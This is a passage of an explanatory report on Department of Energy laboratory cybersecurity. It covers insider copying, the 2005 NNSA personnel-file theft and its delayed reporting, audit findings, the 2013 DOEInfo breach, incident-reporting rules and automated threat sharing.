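An air gap stops an outsider from connecting to a classified computer. The scanning worker had a security clearance and a reason to be in the room, so she could copy files to a USB drive and carry it out in her pocket.

The vault also contained an unclassified computer with open ports and a connection to the yellow network, which reached the internet. Somebody could have copied classified files to a flash drive, plugged it into that computer and sent the files anywhere. Guards searching bags at the exit would not have caught this. Friedman described it as a weakness, not as something the worker had done.

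An inventory can reveal that a registered disk is missing, but this worker seems to have copied classified files to a flash drive that nobody had registered. All of the laboratory's official disks could have been in place when she left with the copies. Sealed ports and locked racks would have made copying harder. Logs of files written to external devices might have revealed the copying, if someone other than the room's administrator read them.

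### The theft from NNSA's service centre

The file stolen from NNSA's service centre in Albuquerque listed 1,502 people, most of them contractors' employees. Brooks testified that it contained their names, Social Security numbers, employer codes and security clearance levels. The Vindicator's *Workers file stolen by hacker* reported that it also contained dates of birth. The file would have been more useful to a spy than the visitor list that Oak Ridge lost in 2007, because it identified people with access to nuclear secrets.

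News of the theft travelled slowly:

1. In June 2004 an intruder took the file from an unclassified system, according to Route Fifty's *Energy ups security efforts after loss of employee data* (2006).
2. In August or September 2005 one of the department's computer security teams found evidence of an unusual data transmission. If both dates are right, the theft had gone unnoticed for at least 14 months.
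3. In late September 2005 the head of NNSA's counterintelligence office told Brooks.
4. In November 2005 the department appointed a new chief information officer, Tom Pyke, and a new head of intelligence and counterintelligence. Neither learned the details of the theft until the following June.
5. On 7 June 2006 Pyke and David Garman, the under secretary for energy, science and environment, heard about the stolen file. The Secretary, Samuel Bodman, heard at about the same time.
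6. On the evening of 8 June the House subcommittee found out, a few hours before a hearing on the department's computer security.

Nobody had told the 1,502 people, and the department had not notified law enforcement, according to Route Fifty's *Energy data latest to be victimized* (2006).

### The officials' explanations

Brooks told the subcommittee that the chief information officer "builds the wall" and that counterintelligence handles any intruder who gets over it. The department and NNSA had separate counterintelligence offices, and each seemed to have assumed that the other had informed Secretary Bodman. Brooks said he had learned only that week that Bodman did not know.

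Pyke said staff had briefed him on sophisticated attacks when he arrived, but not on the loss of this file. As he understood it, investigators first put the loss in writing in the week of the hearing, after a long inquiry. His account is hard to reconcile with Brooks's testimony that he had known about the stolen records since September, unless Brooks had heard a preliminary finding. Pyke also argued that staff did not need to know a file's contents to protect it. That is a fair point about firewalls, but the people listed in the file could protect their credit only if somebody warned them.

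Garman had a simpler explanation. Brooks confirmed that, as far as he knew, everybody involved worked for him and not for Garman.

Brooks would explain only in closed session why NNSA had not told its employees. He said the department had no formal rule requiring notification. In the public summary of the inquiry, the Inspector General recommended that the department make sure it understands other agencies' decisions that affect its work, which hints at another reason. Counterintelligence investigators may have wanted to keep the discovery quiet so that the intruder would not change methods. That could justify a delay in telling 1,502 employees, but not in telling the Secretary. One member of Congress pointed out that the Department of Veterans Affairs had recently lost data on 26.5 million people and told Congress within about three weeks.

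The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Special Inquiry Report Relating to the Department of Energy's Response* (2006) called the handling of the theft "largely dysfunctional". Investigators interviewed 46 people, some of whom remembered key events differently. The investigators blamed poor judgement, weak communication, confusion about who was responsible and NNSA's semi-separate position within the department. Brooks took full responsibility for failing to make sure that the Secretary and the employees knew about the theft, but the inquiry found that seven other senior officials shared some of the responsibility.

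Joe Barton, the chairman of the full House committee, had already called for Brooks to resign. The Inspector General asked the department to consider whether to discipline anyone.

### What a reporting rule must do

In July 2004, NNSA's top officials heard about the missing disks within eight days, before anyone had established whether the disks existed. In 2005, investigators studied the stolen file for months without the Secretary knowing. To avoid both mistakes, a reporting rule should require staff to tell senior managers about a serious suspicion at once, and require managers to match their response to the evidence so far.

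The rule can't cover every attack. Pyke said that outsiders tried to break into the department's systems several hundred thousand times a day, and a Secretary who got a report on each attempt would soon ignore the reports. A better trigger for a report is evidence that data has left the network or that a classified item is missing.

One named person should be responsible for sending the report. When two offices share the job, each may expect the other to do it, which is the problem Brooks described. As an invented example, suppose that an office acting alone would inform the Secretary 90% of the time, but that two offices sharing the job would each do so only 30% of the time. The chance that at least one sends a report is then 51% (1 − 0.7²). The sender should also have to get an acknowledgement. The lack of one would have shown Brooks in September 2005 that Bodman had not heard.

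The report should state what staff have checked and who checked it. At Los Alamos, someone independent of those who had signed the inventory sheet could have asked whether the disks had ever existed. Meanwhile, managers could have stopped only the work with removable media, as Nanos did on 15 July, and kept the rest of the laboratory open. Pay for the first two days of the complete halt came to a disputed $8 million. The media-only halt at the department's other sites cost a reported $13.2 million in total.

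The comparison is not entirely fair to Nanos, because he also had a serious laser accident to deal with, and NNSA's local manager agreed that he should stop all work. But the accident was a much stronger reason to close laboratories with dangerous equipment than to stop administrative work, which managers classed as low risk.

Staff also need to be able to report a problem without damaging their careers. Friedman testified that the department had failed to report up to half of the cyberattacks it should have reported to the authorities. Pyke thought reporting had improved since then, but agreed that some people kept quiet for fear of stigma. Los Alamos had good reason to dismiss employees for falsifying a count. But if it also punished people for honestly reporting a discrepancy, more of them would be tempted to sign the sheet without checking.

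There should be a separate deadline for telling people that an intruder has taken their data. Investigators may sometimes have a good reason to delay, but a named official should approve the delay in writing and review it every few weeks. Under such a rule, an official would have had to decide repeatedly not to tell 1,502 people, and the delay could not have continued just because each office thought another was notifying them.

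## What auditors found when they tested laboratory networks

The department's Inspector General tests some of its sites for network weaknesses every year, and GAO has examined Los Alamos and NNSA in more detail. Their reports contain the most specific public evidence of how well the laboratories protect their computers. But the Inspector General withholds the names of most sites, and auditors seldom say whether a weakness was in an office network or close to a research system.

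### How the audits work

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires the Department of Energy's Inspector General to evaluate the department's unclassified cybersecurity every year, as the Inspector General already did under a 2002 law. *The Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), the Inspector General's report on the fiscal 2024 evaluation, covers 29 locations. The department is too large to test in full each year, so evaluators chose systems by judgement rather than at random, and they warned that the results might not represent the whole department. Some of the locations were headquarters offices, so a given finding may not concern a national laboratory.

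Evaluators read a site's security plans, interview its staff and check whether earlier problems still exist. They also run vulnerability scanners, which contact each machine on a network, identify its software and compare the versions with a list of known flaws. In an authenticated scan, the scanner also logs in to the machine, so it can find outdated programs that are invisible from outside. In a penetration test, testers try to break in. The evaluators tried various methods of attack in fiscal 2024, but not every possible one.

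A finding is a weakness that auditors have documented, such as a printer that still has its factory password, even if no intruder has ever touched it. A breach is an actual intrusion, which can happen at a site with no findings if the intruder has a zero-day exploit.

The Inspector General gives each site the details of its own weaknesses and leaves them out of the public report. This makes sense because many of the flaws are still unfixed, and a list by site would help an intruder choose a target. But when a laboratory is breached, outsiders usually can't find out whether auditors had warned it.

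### Results for fiscal 2021 to 2026

Each year the evaluators check how many of their earlier recommendations the sites have carried out.

| Fiscal year | Earlier recommendations | Closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35 | 27 | 77% |
| 2022 | 61 | 23 | 38% |
| 2023 | 73 | 45 | 62% |
| 2024 | 63 | 19 | 30% |

The 2024 share is the lowest of the four, although three sites had asked the evaluators not to retest them because their repairs were unfinished. The evaluators left 44 earlier recommendations open and made 79 new ones. Sites closed three of the new ones before the year ended, leaving 120 recommendations open.

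At six of the 29 locations, the accounting firm KPMG also answered 37 standard questions about how well the site managed security. It rated each answer from 1 (improvised) to 5 (optimized), and the White House budget office counts 4 or above as effective. Only 52 of the 222 ratings, or 23%, were that high. Sites did best on strong login checks for administrators' accounts, which were effective at five of the six. No site had effective controls against exfiltration, the removal of data from a network, which the intruders at Oak Ridge and Jefferson achieved in 2011.

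Much less detail is public for fiscal 2025. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), a letter dated 9 March, lists 33 findings, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. Auditors made 73 recommendations for 30 of the findings and tracked the other three in separate reports. They also judged that weak access controls over several financial systems amounted to a significant deficiency. The table has no row for 2025 because the status of each finding is in a restricted part of the letter.

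In May 2026 the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General released only a summary of a KPMG audit of how the department governs its cybersecurity. *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) names eight areas to improve and makes 11 recommendations, all of which the department accepted. KPMG found that some contracts and policies were out of date and that the department had no complete inventory of its information systems, including those that hold personal data.

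### Why more testing produces more findings

The Inspector General counted 123 recommendations in fiscal 2024, nearly double the number from the year before. The increase may mean that security got worse, or that auditors tested more systems or tested them more thoroughly.

Suppose a site has 20 outdated programs. Auditors run a scan from outside that finds 30% of them, so they report six. The next year they run an authenticated scan that finds 80%, so they report 16. The site's record looks nearly three times as bad, although its software hasn't changed.

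At one unnamed site, evaluators found more than 510 serious or moderate flaws from missing updates on 15 servers in fiscal 2023, and 660 on 18 servers in fiscal 2024. The total rose 29%, but the number per server tested rose only from about 34 to 37. The increase in the share of servers with such flaws, from 67% to 94%, is more worrying.

The total for fiscal 2024 also includes recommendations from other audits that year, such as one on ransomware. Some of the six recommendations about recovering from disruption may have come from that audit. The evaluators had made none on that subject in the previous two years.

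A count of recommendations can also understate the problems. The evaluators made no recommendations about supply-chain risk in any of the three years to 2024, but three of KPMG's six sites got the lowest possible rating for how they checked that outside suppliers met security requirements. Repeat findings and the share of machines affected are better measures than a total, because they depend less on how much the auditors chose to test and write up.

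### GAO's tests of Los Alamos's unclassified network

GAO's two reviews of Los Alamos are unusual because they name the laboratory and describe some of its weaknesses. The first, conducted from May 2007 to September 2008, covered the protected unclassified network, known as yellow, which had more than 25,000 devices. Intruders stole data from that network during the review.

Los Alamos required a token, a PIN and a one-time code to enter the network. Once inside, however, a user could create a simple password as another way into email and shared files. An intruder who guessed or stole that password could have read the email and files without the token.

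Administrators also managed internal firewalls and switches over unencrypted connections, and they shared the factory logins of some network devices. An intruder listening to the traffic could have copied an administrator's password and changed the rules separating parts of the network. If this practice had continued until 2011, an intruder could have used it to remove a barrier protecting the research clusters on the yellow network.

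GAO also found gaps in the laboratory's own scans, which left out databases and did not log in to the machines they tested. Staff had missed a critical operating system update, and the email system accepted attachment types that could install malicious software.

GAO now lists all 11 of its public recommendations as implemented. Most were about management, including risk assessments, test procedures, budgets and foreign nationals' access. For several, GAO relied on checks by NNSA and its local office. In a restricted report, GAO made another 41 recommendations about specific technical flaws. NNSA accepted these too, but the public list does not include them, so readers cannot use it to confirm that Los Alamos eliminated the simple passwords or encrypted its administrators' connections.

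### GAO's tests of the classified network

GAO then tested five important systems on Los Alamos's classified network between November 2008 and July 2009. That network had about 3,800 users and no outside access, so GAO was mainly concerned about a knowledgeable insider. The public report omits examples, but it describes the main risks:

- The laboratory did not always manage passwords securely, so an insider might guess a colleague's and use it.
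- Some users had more access than their work required and could have opened classified data they did not need.
- Logs recorded logins but missed other events, which would have made misuse harder to detect or investigate.
- Staff did not mark the classification level of individual files or keep an inventory of them.

The laboratory had responded to its 2004 disk scare by moving data onto this network and counting the remaining disks every day. It could notice a missing disk, but it had no inventory showing how many classified documents were on the network or what kinds they were.

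These tests took place around the time Los Alamos finished a long list of security repairs, which the Secretary of Energy had ordered in July 2007 with a deadline of December 2008. Los Alamos had reapproved all its classified systems, as ordered, but GAO's testers found numerous flaws that the laboratory's own tests had missed. The laboratory's tests had found 104 weaknesses in the same five systems, and it did not yet have plans to correct them. Completing a required action is therefore weaker evidence of security than passing a new independent test.

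NNSA replied that the laboratory had improved and that GAO should mention this. GAO declined because it had not tested the corrections. It also made 21 technical recommendations in a classified report.

### GAO's 2022 review of NNSA

GAO later examined NNSA and the seven contractors that run its sites, including the three weapons laboratories. This time it reviewed documents and interviewed officials instead of scanning machines. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) measures the agency and its contractors against six basic practices, such as deciding who is responsible for managing risk.

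NNSA had fully adopted four of the six practices for ordinary IT, according to Defense One (2022). Ordinary IT included the computers used to design weapons, and NNSA and some of its contractors lacked a complete strategy for monitoring it continuously, as FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration* explains. Without regular monitoring, a flaw that appears just after an inspection can remain until the next one.

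Three of the seven contractors also believed that their contracts did not require them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Weapon Development and Manufacturing Needs More Cybersecurity, Watchdog Says* (2022). NNSA's directive did require it. This matters because subcontractors can have a great deal of access. The worker who took classified files home from Los Alamos in 2006 worked for one.

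NNSA agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations, but eight months later, in May 2023, it had not fully carried out any of them (GAO). In June 2023, NNSA was still compiling an inventory of the computers built into its weapons and manufacturing equipment, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023).

### Four recurring weaknesses

Most of the technical findings fall into four groups. The examples in this table come from unnamed sites in the fiscal 2024 evaluation.

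| Weakness | Example | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software | More than 120 serious flaws on 58 of 62 workstations, from software its makers no longer supported | Take over a machine with a known method of attack |
| Weak access control | Nine office printers and similar devices with default logins, and five file shares open without a password | Read sensitive files without stealing a login |
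| Missing inventories | Five separate lists for one system, with eight components that were not physically there | Use a machine that administrators have lost track of |
| Poor monitoring | A financial application that did not record what users did | Change or copy records without leaving evidence |

The groups overlap. For example, a scanner won't check a server for missing updates unless somebody has included its address. One site still had devices with default passwords a year after auditors first reported the problem, partly because staff had accidentally left a range of addresses out of their scans.

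All four weaknesses also appeared in GAO's reviews of Los Alamos 15 years earlier.

### Why the weaknesses return

New flaws appear constantly, so some of the auditors' findings would recur even at a well-run site. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General also found several causes that the sites could control.

Two sites counted the deadline for installing an update from the day they discovered it was missing. NIST tells agencies to set priorities by the update's release date. Suppose a software maker releases an update on 1 January, a scan finds it missing on 1 March, and the site allows 30 days to install it. The deadline is 31 March if the site counts from discovery, but 31 January if it counts from release. Intruders can start studying an update as soon as it is public, so counting from discovery can give them two extra months.

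At another site, two organisations each thought the other was responsible for updating the same workstations. Elsewhere, 13 of 25 administrators and other users with special rights had missed their yearly training, but the security team had no power to suspend their accounts. One system last received formal approval to operate in 2014. Its managers began to renew the approval in 2017, then decided to retire the system and never finished the renewal. They postponed repairs because they planned to retire it, and in 2024 it was still running with many of its weaknesses uncorrected.

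Contracts can also slow down changes, because a new federal standard may not bind a laboratory's operating contractor until the department adds it to the contract. KPMG found outdated contracts in 2026. At four of the six sites it rated in fiscal 2024, 82 of 101 systems still followed an edition of the federal security controls that NIST had withdrawn in September 2021. At least 46 of those systems handled personal data.

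Sites most often blamed a lack of money or staff, or said they had put other repairs first. The auditors cannot easily check these explanations. Los Alamos asked NNSA for $27 million for cybersecurity in fiscal 2008 and received $18 million. Its officials said the shortfall prevented them from running an effective program for inventories and updates, but NNSA's chief information officer replied that the laboratory had not justified its requests. Both could have been right, since a laboratory without a good inventory would struggle to show what it needed to protect.

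A lack of money does not explain all the weaknesses auditors found. It costs very little to change a printer's default password or to decide which of two offices should install updates.

Two sites disputed four of the 79 new recommendations in fiscal 2024, and two disputed nine of the 73 in fiscal 2025. The Inspector General kept the disputed recommendations open because its tests supported them. The public reports do not give the sites' arguments, so outsiders cannot judge these disagreements. A site may have a good reason to refuse a recommendation, such as an update that would stop an old instrument from working.

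### The July 2013 breach

The best comparison of audit findings with a real breach comes from the department's headquarters. In July 2013 intruders stole personal records from DOEInfo, a database of current and former employees, their dependants and contractors. They got in through a gateway called the Management Information System, which anyone could reach from the internet with a username and password, although staff needed stronger proof of identity to read their email from outside.

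The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's July 2013 Cyber Security Breach* (2013) reconstructs how the department missed its chances to prevent the theft:

1. In July 2012 the maker of the software behind the gateway ended its main support for that version. The department did not buy extended support.
2. In January 2013 the maker identified the flaw that the intruders later used.
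3. In March the department bought a newer version for about $4,200. Scans in March and April found the old software and several of its flaws, but nobody corrected them.
4. In June staff began testing the new version. They delayed installing it because it did not work properly with a connected system.
5. On 2 July a developer noticed something odd in the database's logs. An official concluded that somebody was repeatedly trying to reach the server.
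6. On 24 July the intruders got in. The next day the server ran out of disk space, and staff deleted the largest unnecessary file without investigating where it had come from.
7. On 26 July the intruders gained unlimited access to the database and copied data with more than 600 queries.
8. On 8 August staff discovered the theft and took the gateway offline.

The intruders therefore went undetected for 15 days, but they had stolen the data after two. Investigating the full disk on 25 July was probably the last good chance to stop the theft. The Inspector General suspected that the intruders had filled it while preparing to copy data out.

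The chief information officer's staff and the finance office each thought the other was responsible for updating the gateway's software. Officials also believed they had no authority to disconnect a dangerous system against its owner's wishes. In 2005, similar confusion between two offices had kept the Secretary from hearing about NNSA's stolen personnel file.

The department first reported about 53,000 victims. The Inspector General's staff found up to 150,000 nine-digit numbers in the stolen data that could have been Social Security numbers, and the department then raised its count to 104,179 people. Of the 543 stolen tables, 354 contained Social Security numbers, all unencrypted. The finance office argued that encryption would not have stopped this attack, which is plausible because a database normally decrypts records for anyone who queries it with sufficient rights. Deleting records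 would have helped more, and by 25 October the finance office had archived or deleted 152 of the tables that contained Social Security numbers.

### What the breach cost

The department expected to spend $1.6 million on credit monitoring and a call centre. It also let each affected federal employee take up to four hours of paid leave to deal with the theft, which the Inspector General valued at up to $2.1 million. Together these come to up to $3.7 million, or about $36 per victim, not counting any cost of rebuilding the system.

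That is roughly 880 times the price of the upgrade, but the comparison makes the upgrade look like a better deal than it was. The department had already bought the new software and still needed staff to make it work with the connected system. It also could not know which of its many old systems intruders would attack.

A fairer test is how much an upgrade would have to reduce the chance of a breach to be worth its price. If testing and installation had cost $100,000, an invented figure, the total would have been $104,200, or 2.8% of $3.7 million. The upgrade would then have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of this breach by at least 2.8 percentage points. That seems very likely for a server open to the internet, with a published flaw and a valuable database behind it, but it might not be for an isolated machine with nothing sensitive on it.

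### Whether findings predict breaches

The Inspector General had criticised the department's handling of known software flaws in each of the nine years before the breach. Nextgov's *Energy IG Reports Dating to 2009 Foreshadowed Hack That Hit 104,000* (2013) notes that inspectors had also warned about unencrypted data. So inspectors had identified the kind of weakness the intruders used.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that auditors predicted the breach. They found similar flaws somewhere in the department every year, so almost any breach through an outdated program would seem to confirm their warnings. The Inspector General also investigated the gateway only after the breach, when it was easier to recognise which flaws mattered.

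A proper test would compare breach rates at sites with a particular finding and sites without it. In fiscal 2024, evaluators found outdated software at nine of the 29 locations. Suppose that intruders later broke into three of the 29, including two of those nine. The breach rate would be 22% at the sites with outdated software and 5% at the others, but a result at least as lopsided would occur by chance more than one time in five. With so few breaches, a researcher would need many years of data, as well as the names of the sites, which are secret.

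The known breaches suggest that audits are better at revealing the weaknesses behind some attacks than others. Auditors look for default passwords and missing inventories, and a good audit might have caught both at Idaho before the 2020 break-in. A review of users' rights could have identified the Oak Ridge employee's account that let malware spread in 2011. But a scan for known flaws would not have found the SharePoint zero-day in 2025. The SolarWinds attack would have been even harder to catch, because a machine with the malicious update would have looked fully up to date.

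Before the 2013 breach, the department had much more useful warnings than the yearly audits. Its own scans in March and April identified the outdated software on that server, and its staff knew that intruders had breached the gateway in May 2011 and January 2012. After the second breach, a finance official told senior security staff that he was worried about the gateway's direct connection to the internet. The department could have moved it to the internal network while finishing the upgrade, but did so only ten days after discovering the theft.

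## Incident counts and the bodies that respond to incidents

A laboratory that discovers a break-in has to report it to one of the department's response centres. Most published incident counts come from these reports, so interpreting the counts requires knowing which incidents the laboratories had to report and how many of those they left out.

### How an incident becomes a report

The most detailed public version of the Department of Energy's incident-reporting rules dates from October 2007, when the Computer Incident Advisory Capability (CIAC) was the department's central response team. CIAC (2007) told every site, including those run by contractors, to sort incidents into two types. Type 1 covered successful incidents, such as intrusions, infections, defaced websites and missing laptops. Type 2 covered attempted intrusions and scans that stood out from routine daily activity. Staff also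 rated the potential harm, and the incident's type and rating together set the deadline for reporting it.

| Type | Low harm | Moderate harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (successful) | 4 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 2 (attempted) | 1 week | 48 hours | 24 hours |

Laboratory staff who found an infected computer had four hours to report it to CIAC if it held nothing sensitive, but only 45 minutes from discovery if it held Social Security numbers. The White House budget office wanted US-CERT to hear about incidents involving such data within an hour, so the shorter deadline left CIAC 15 minutes to pass the report on.

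Persistent attempts to infect a machine counted as Type 1 even if they all failed, so the number of Type 1 reports can include unsuccessful attacks. Staff had 24 hours for an initial investigation, and the ordinary deadlines ran from when they decided that an incident had occurred. A site could therefore meet every deadline and still send its report more than a day after the first sign of trouble.

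In December 2003, auditors found that 54% of the department's organisations were not reporting attacks as required. From February 2004, sites with nothing to report had to confirm this to CIAC by email every month. With these emails, a response centre can tell which sites have nothing to report and which have forgotten to report, but it can't learn of intrusions that a site's own staff have missed.

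The U.S. Department of Energy's current rules are in *Department of Energy Cybersecurity Program* (2024), an order that applies to the laboratories through their contracts. The order leaves most deadlines to the response centres' own procedures.

### Two response centres

| Body | Dates | Role |
|---|---|---|
| CIAC | 1989 to 2008 | Team at Livermore serving the whole department |
| IARC (Information Assurance Response Center) | Since June 2000 | NNSA's own centre, in Las Vegas |
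| DOE-CIRC (DOE Cyber Incident Response Capability) | From October 2008 | Intended replacement for both |
| JC3 (Joint Cybersecurity Coordination Center) | By October 2011 | Successor to DOE-CIRC |
| iJC3 (JC3 with "Integrated" added to its name) | By April 2024 | The department's present centre |

NNSA set up IARC to monitor a classified network it was building. Because the network was late, IARC's staff began detecting and analysing incidents for NNSA's sites, work that was already part of CIAC's job. By fiscal 2006, IARC served nine sites on a budget of $5 million, while CIAC had $6.8 million to serve the whole department, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Cyber Security Incident Management Program* (2008).

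The auditors counted as many as eight bodies whose work partly overlapped. When a report from an NNSA site lacked important details, CIAC's staff often could not phone the site and had to ask IARC. To show the danger of such divisions, the auditors cited the theft of a personnel file from NNSA, which the Secretary learned of ten months late.

In 2008 the U.S. Department of Energy announced that DOE-CIRC would replace both CIAC and IARC on 1 October, but IARC continued to operate. By fiscal 2012 its budget had tripled to about $15.5 million, compared with $9.8 million for JC3, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Department's Cyber Security Incident Management Program* (2012). IARC, JC3 and a shared program of network sensors together cost more than $30 million a year.

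Some of this duplication was justified. The shared sensors generally sat outside each site's firewall, where they could record data leaving for an unfamiliar address but not an intruder moving between office machines, so IARC also installed sensors inside. It had less reason to install its own external sensors, since Los Alamos and Sandia's California campus were already using the shared ones. Staff at two sites also told the auditors that they had built their own forensic teams because the central laboratory was too slow.

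Separate reporting channels are harder to defend, because an attack on several laboratories may look like unrelated incidents to each centre. The department also twice weakened its written rules shortly before such an attack:

- In April 2007 it replaced a detailed incident manual with general guidance that had no structured process for responding to an attack on several sites. The phishing campaign against Oak Ridge and other laboratories began that October.
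- In May 2011 it cancelled the next manual, and the new order had the same gap. Intruders broke into Jefferson's web servers that month, and Jefferson and Pacific Northwest both disconnected in July.

There is no evidence that better rules would have changed the outcome of either attack. But in its own review after a severe incident in 2011, which the auditors do not name, the department blamed fragmented response centres and poor communication channels. Officials then approved a plan to bring NNSA into an expanded JC3 by the end of that fiscal year, but missed the deadline.

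Both centres still exist. Under the 2024 order, sites report most incidents to iJC3, and those involving classified information or national security systems to IARC. NNSA's sites also report losses of sensitive unclassified information to IARC. The department seems to have settled for dividing the work instead of merging the centres. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Integrated Joint Cybersecurity Coordination Center (iJC3)* nevertheless defines iJC3 as the coordinating body for the whole department, including NNSA and the laboratories.

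Contracts still used the old names for some time after the changes. Berkeley Lab published a list of its contractual duties that still included reporting incidents to DOE-CIRC, and noted beside that entry that its staff reported them to JC3.

### Late and missing reports

For the 2012 audit, the Inspector General's staff examined 223 reports from seven sites and found that 91 (41%) were late. Ten of the incidents involved personal data, and sites reported some of these up to 15 hours after the 45-minute deadline. Reports often left out the date of the incident or the number of machines affected.

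The auditors also looked at 148 incidents that sites should have reported to JC3 and found that sites had not reported 31 of them (21%). The rules covered all lost equipment, but some sites did not report encrypted equipment because officials reasonably saw no risk that anyone could read the data. Most sites also left out incidents that their internal monitoring had caught. This was probably more harmful, since with those reports other laboratories could have searched their own networks for the same intruder.

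The department's sites reported even less to law enforcement. In fiscal 2005, they told the Inspector General's investigators about only 60 of 108 incidents they should have reported. In October 2011, a site told JC3 about a compromised system, but investigators did not hear of it until December. Firewall records and other evidence may disappear in two months.

The available figures do not establish that incident reporting improved between 2005 and 2012. The share of incidents missing from reports was 44% in 2005 and 21% in 2012, but the 2005 figure covers reports to investigators from the whole department, while the 2012 figure covers reports to JC3 from seven sites. In the fiscal 2021 evaluation, the DOE Office of Inspector General (2022) still listed incident response among the department's weaknesses.

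### 1,131 attacks and 159 successes

The best-known count comes from Department of Energy incident reports that USA Today obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The reports covered 1,131 attacks in the 48 months to October 2014, of which 159 succeeded, according to the newspaper's article as reposted by Iowa State University. Gizmodo's *Department of Energy Hacked Over 150 Times in Four Years* reports that the department had redacted the details of the attacks and that officials would not comment on whether the intruders had taken sensitive data.

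The 14% success rate given by The Washington Times (2015) is correctly calculated from these figures, but it covers only reported attacks. In 2006 the department's chief information officer estimated that there were several hundred thousand attempts a day. At 300,000 a day, there would have been about 438 million attempts in those 48 months, and the 159 successes would be about one in 2.8 million.

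The success rate also depends on which failed attempts each site reports. Under the 2007 rules, a system's owner decided which ones stood out from routine activity. If two laboratories each had two successful intrusions, but one reported eight failed attempts and the other reported 198, their success rates would be 20% and 1%.

The reports also omit some successful intrusions. If sites failed to report 21% of them, the share that auditors found for incidents in general, staff detected about 201 intrusions rather than the 159 they reported. Undetected intrusions would add to that total, and the reports contain no information about their number.

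Definitions changed between counts as well. The 2004 figure in this table comes from InformationWeek's *Energy Department Hacked Nearly 200 Times In Last Year*.

| Period | What officials or reporters counted | Number | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2004 | Successful compromises | 199 | 17 |
| Fiscal 2006 | Incidents serious enough for law enforcement | 132 | 11 |
| October 2009 to March 2012 | Incidents the department reported | Over 2,300 | 77 |
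| October 2010 to October 2014 | Attacks in the released records | 1,131 | 24 |
| October 2010 to October 2014 | Successful attacks in the released records | 159 | 3 |

The last two periods overlap by 18 months, so the drop from 77 a month to 24 probably does not reflect a sudden fall in attacks. Softpedia's *US Department of Energy Hacked 159 Times in 4 Years* lists the categories in the released records as malicious code, compromised accounts, denial of service, web defacement and unauthorised use. The list omits lost and stolen equipment, which may account for some of the difference.

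Ninety of the 159 successful attacks (57%) were at the Office of Science, according to Hart Energy. Its laboratories have many outside users, and a site that monitors its network well will find and report more intrusions, so this count does not mean that the laboratories were worse protected than others. If all 90 attacks happened at the office's ten laboratories, they averaged about two a year each.

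Detailed public accounts from those four years cover only three of its laboratories: Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Jefferson. Most of the other successful attacks were probably minor, because one infected computer was enough to count. But The Washington Times reported that intruders gained full administrator's rights in 53 of the 159, which could mean control of anything from one desktop to a domain controller. Unusually, the fiscal 2004 count also includes the number of machines affected. The 199 compromises that year affected 3,531 systems, an average of about 18 each.

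Agencies across the federal government reported 32,211 incidents in fiscal 2023, up nearly 10% from 29,319 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024). Agencies also got better at detecting incidents, which could explain part of the rise. The total does not show what happened at the laboratories.

### Sharing hostile addresses automatically

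A written report may take hours to reach another laboratory, and by then the same intruder may have attacked it too. Staff at Argonne built a faster channel, which they described in Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne develops program for cyber security "Neighborhood Watch"* in 2009. They called it the Federated Model for Cyber Security, and later the Cyber Fed Model. It works roughly like this:

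1. A security system at one laboratory detects an attack, such as somebody at an outside address trying passwords on hundreds of machines.
2. It sends the address to the other members in a form that their computers can read.
3. Each member's system adds the address to its own list, and the firewall can then refuse connections from it.

At first the Cyber Fed Model could send hostile internet addresses and domain names, and Argonne planned to add email addresses and web links, according to VITA Technologies. When the system had about half a dozen active members, CIO reported that they also shared how they had responded to an address. Route Fifty's *Argonne pushes global adoption of Cyber Fed Model* (2018) reported that Argonne was promoting the system for worldwide use by January 2018.

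Argonne described the exchange as near real-time but gave no figure in minutes. How quickly a member blocks an address also depends on whether its firewall acts on warnings automatically or someone must approve the block first. Suppose an intruder attacks ten laboratories from one address, starting a new attack every hour. If the first laboratory detects the attack in ten minutes and the others block the address five minutes later, the warning protects the other nine. It would protect none of them if the intruder attacked all ten at once or used a different address each time.

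The system can't help until somebody detects the attack, which took 37 days at Jefferson in 2011. It would also miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password from an address that no member has flagged. A late warning is still useful because staff can check it against old firewall records.

Automatic blocking can shut out legitimate users at laboratories that serve many outside researchers. If a university's computers share one public address, blocking it because of one infected student laptop could lock out every researcher there who uses a laboratory's supercomputer. A site can reduce the damage by making blocks expire after a few hours and exempting its main partners, though an intruder working from a partner's network would then get through.

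The department now also exchanges indicators (addresses, file names and other traces of an attack) with other agencies and companies. The Inspector General examined this exchange for 2023 and 2024 as part of a joint review of seven agencies. *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2026), made public in April, makes no recommendations and concludes that the department did what the law required.

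Officials complained of "information-sharing fatigue" from the large number of indicators. If each indicator had a one in 10,000 chance of matching harmless traffic on a given day, a list of 10,000 would cause about one false alarm a day and a list of a million would cause about 100, all of which someone would have to check. The evaluators did not find that fatigue had affected sharing in those two years. But they were testing whether the department met its legal duties, so their conclusion is only weak evidence that the shared indicators stopped any intrusions.

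### What Jefferson's staff asked for

Morris and Kowalski ended their 2012 talk about the Jefferson breach by asking the network managers in the audience whether ESnet, the department's high-speed network linking laboratories, should monitor traffic and help respond to attacks. They also asked whether laboratories needed help with monitoring outside working hours, and a dedicated connection to the response centre and to each other for forensic work.

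The question about a dedicated connection makes sense for a laboratory that has just disconnected itself and still needs to send evidence. Jefferson's staff had kept little more than email, and emailing a copy of a one-terabyte disk would take 100,000 messages with ten-megabyte attachments.

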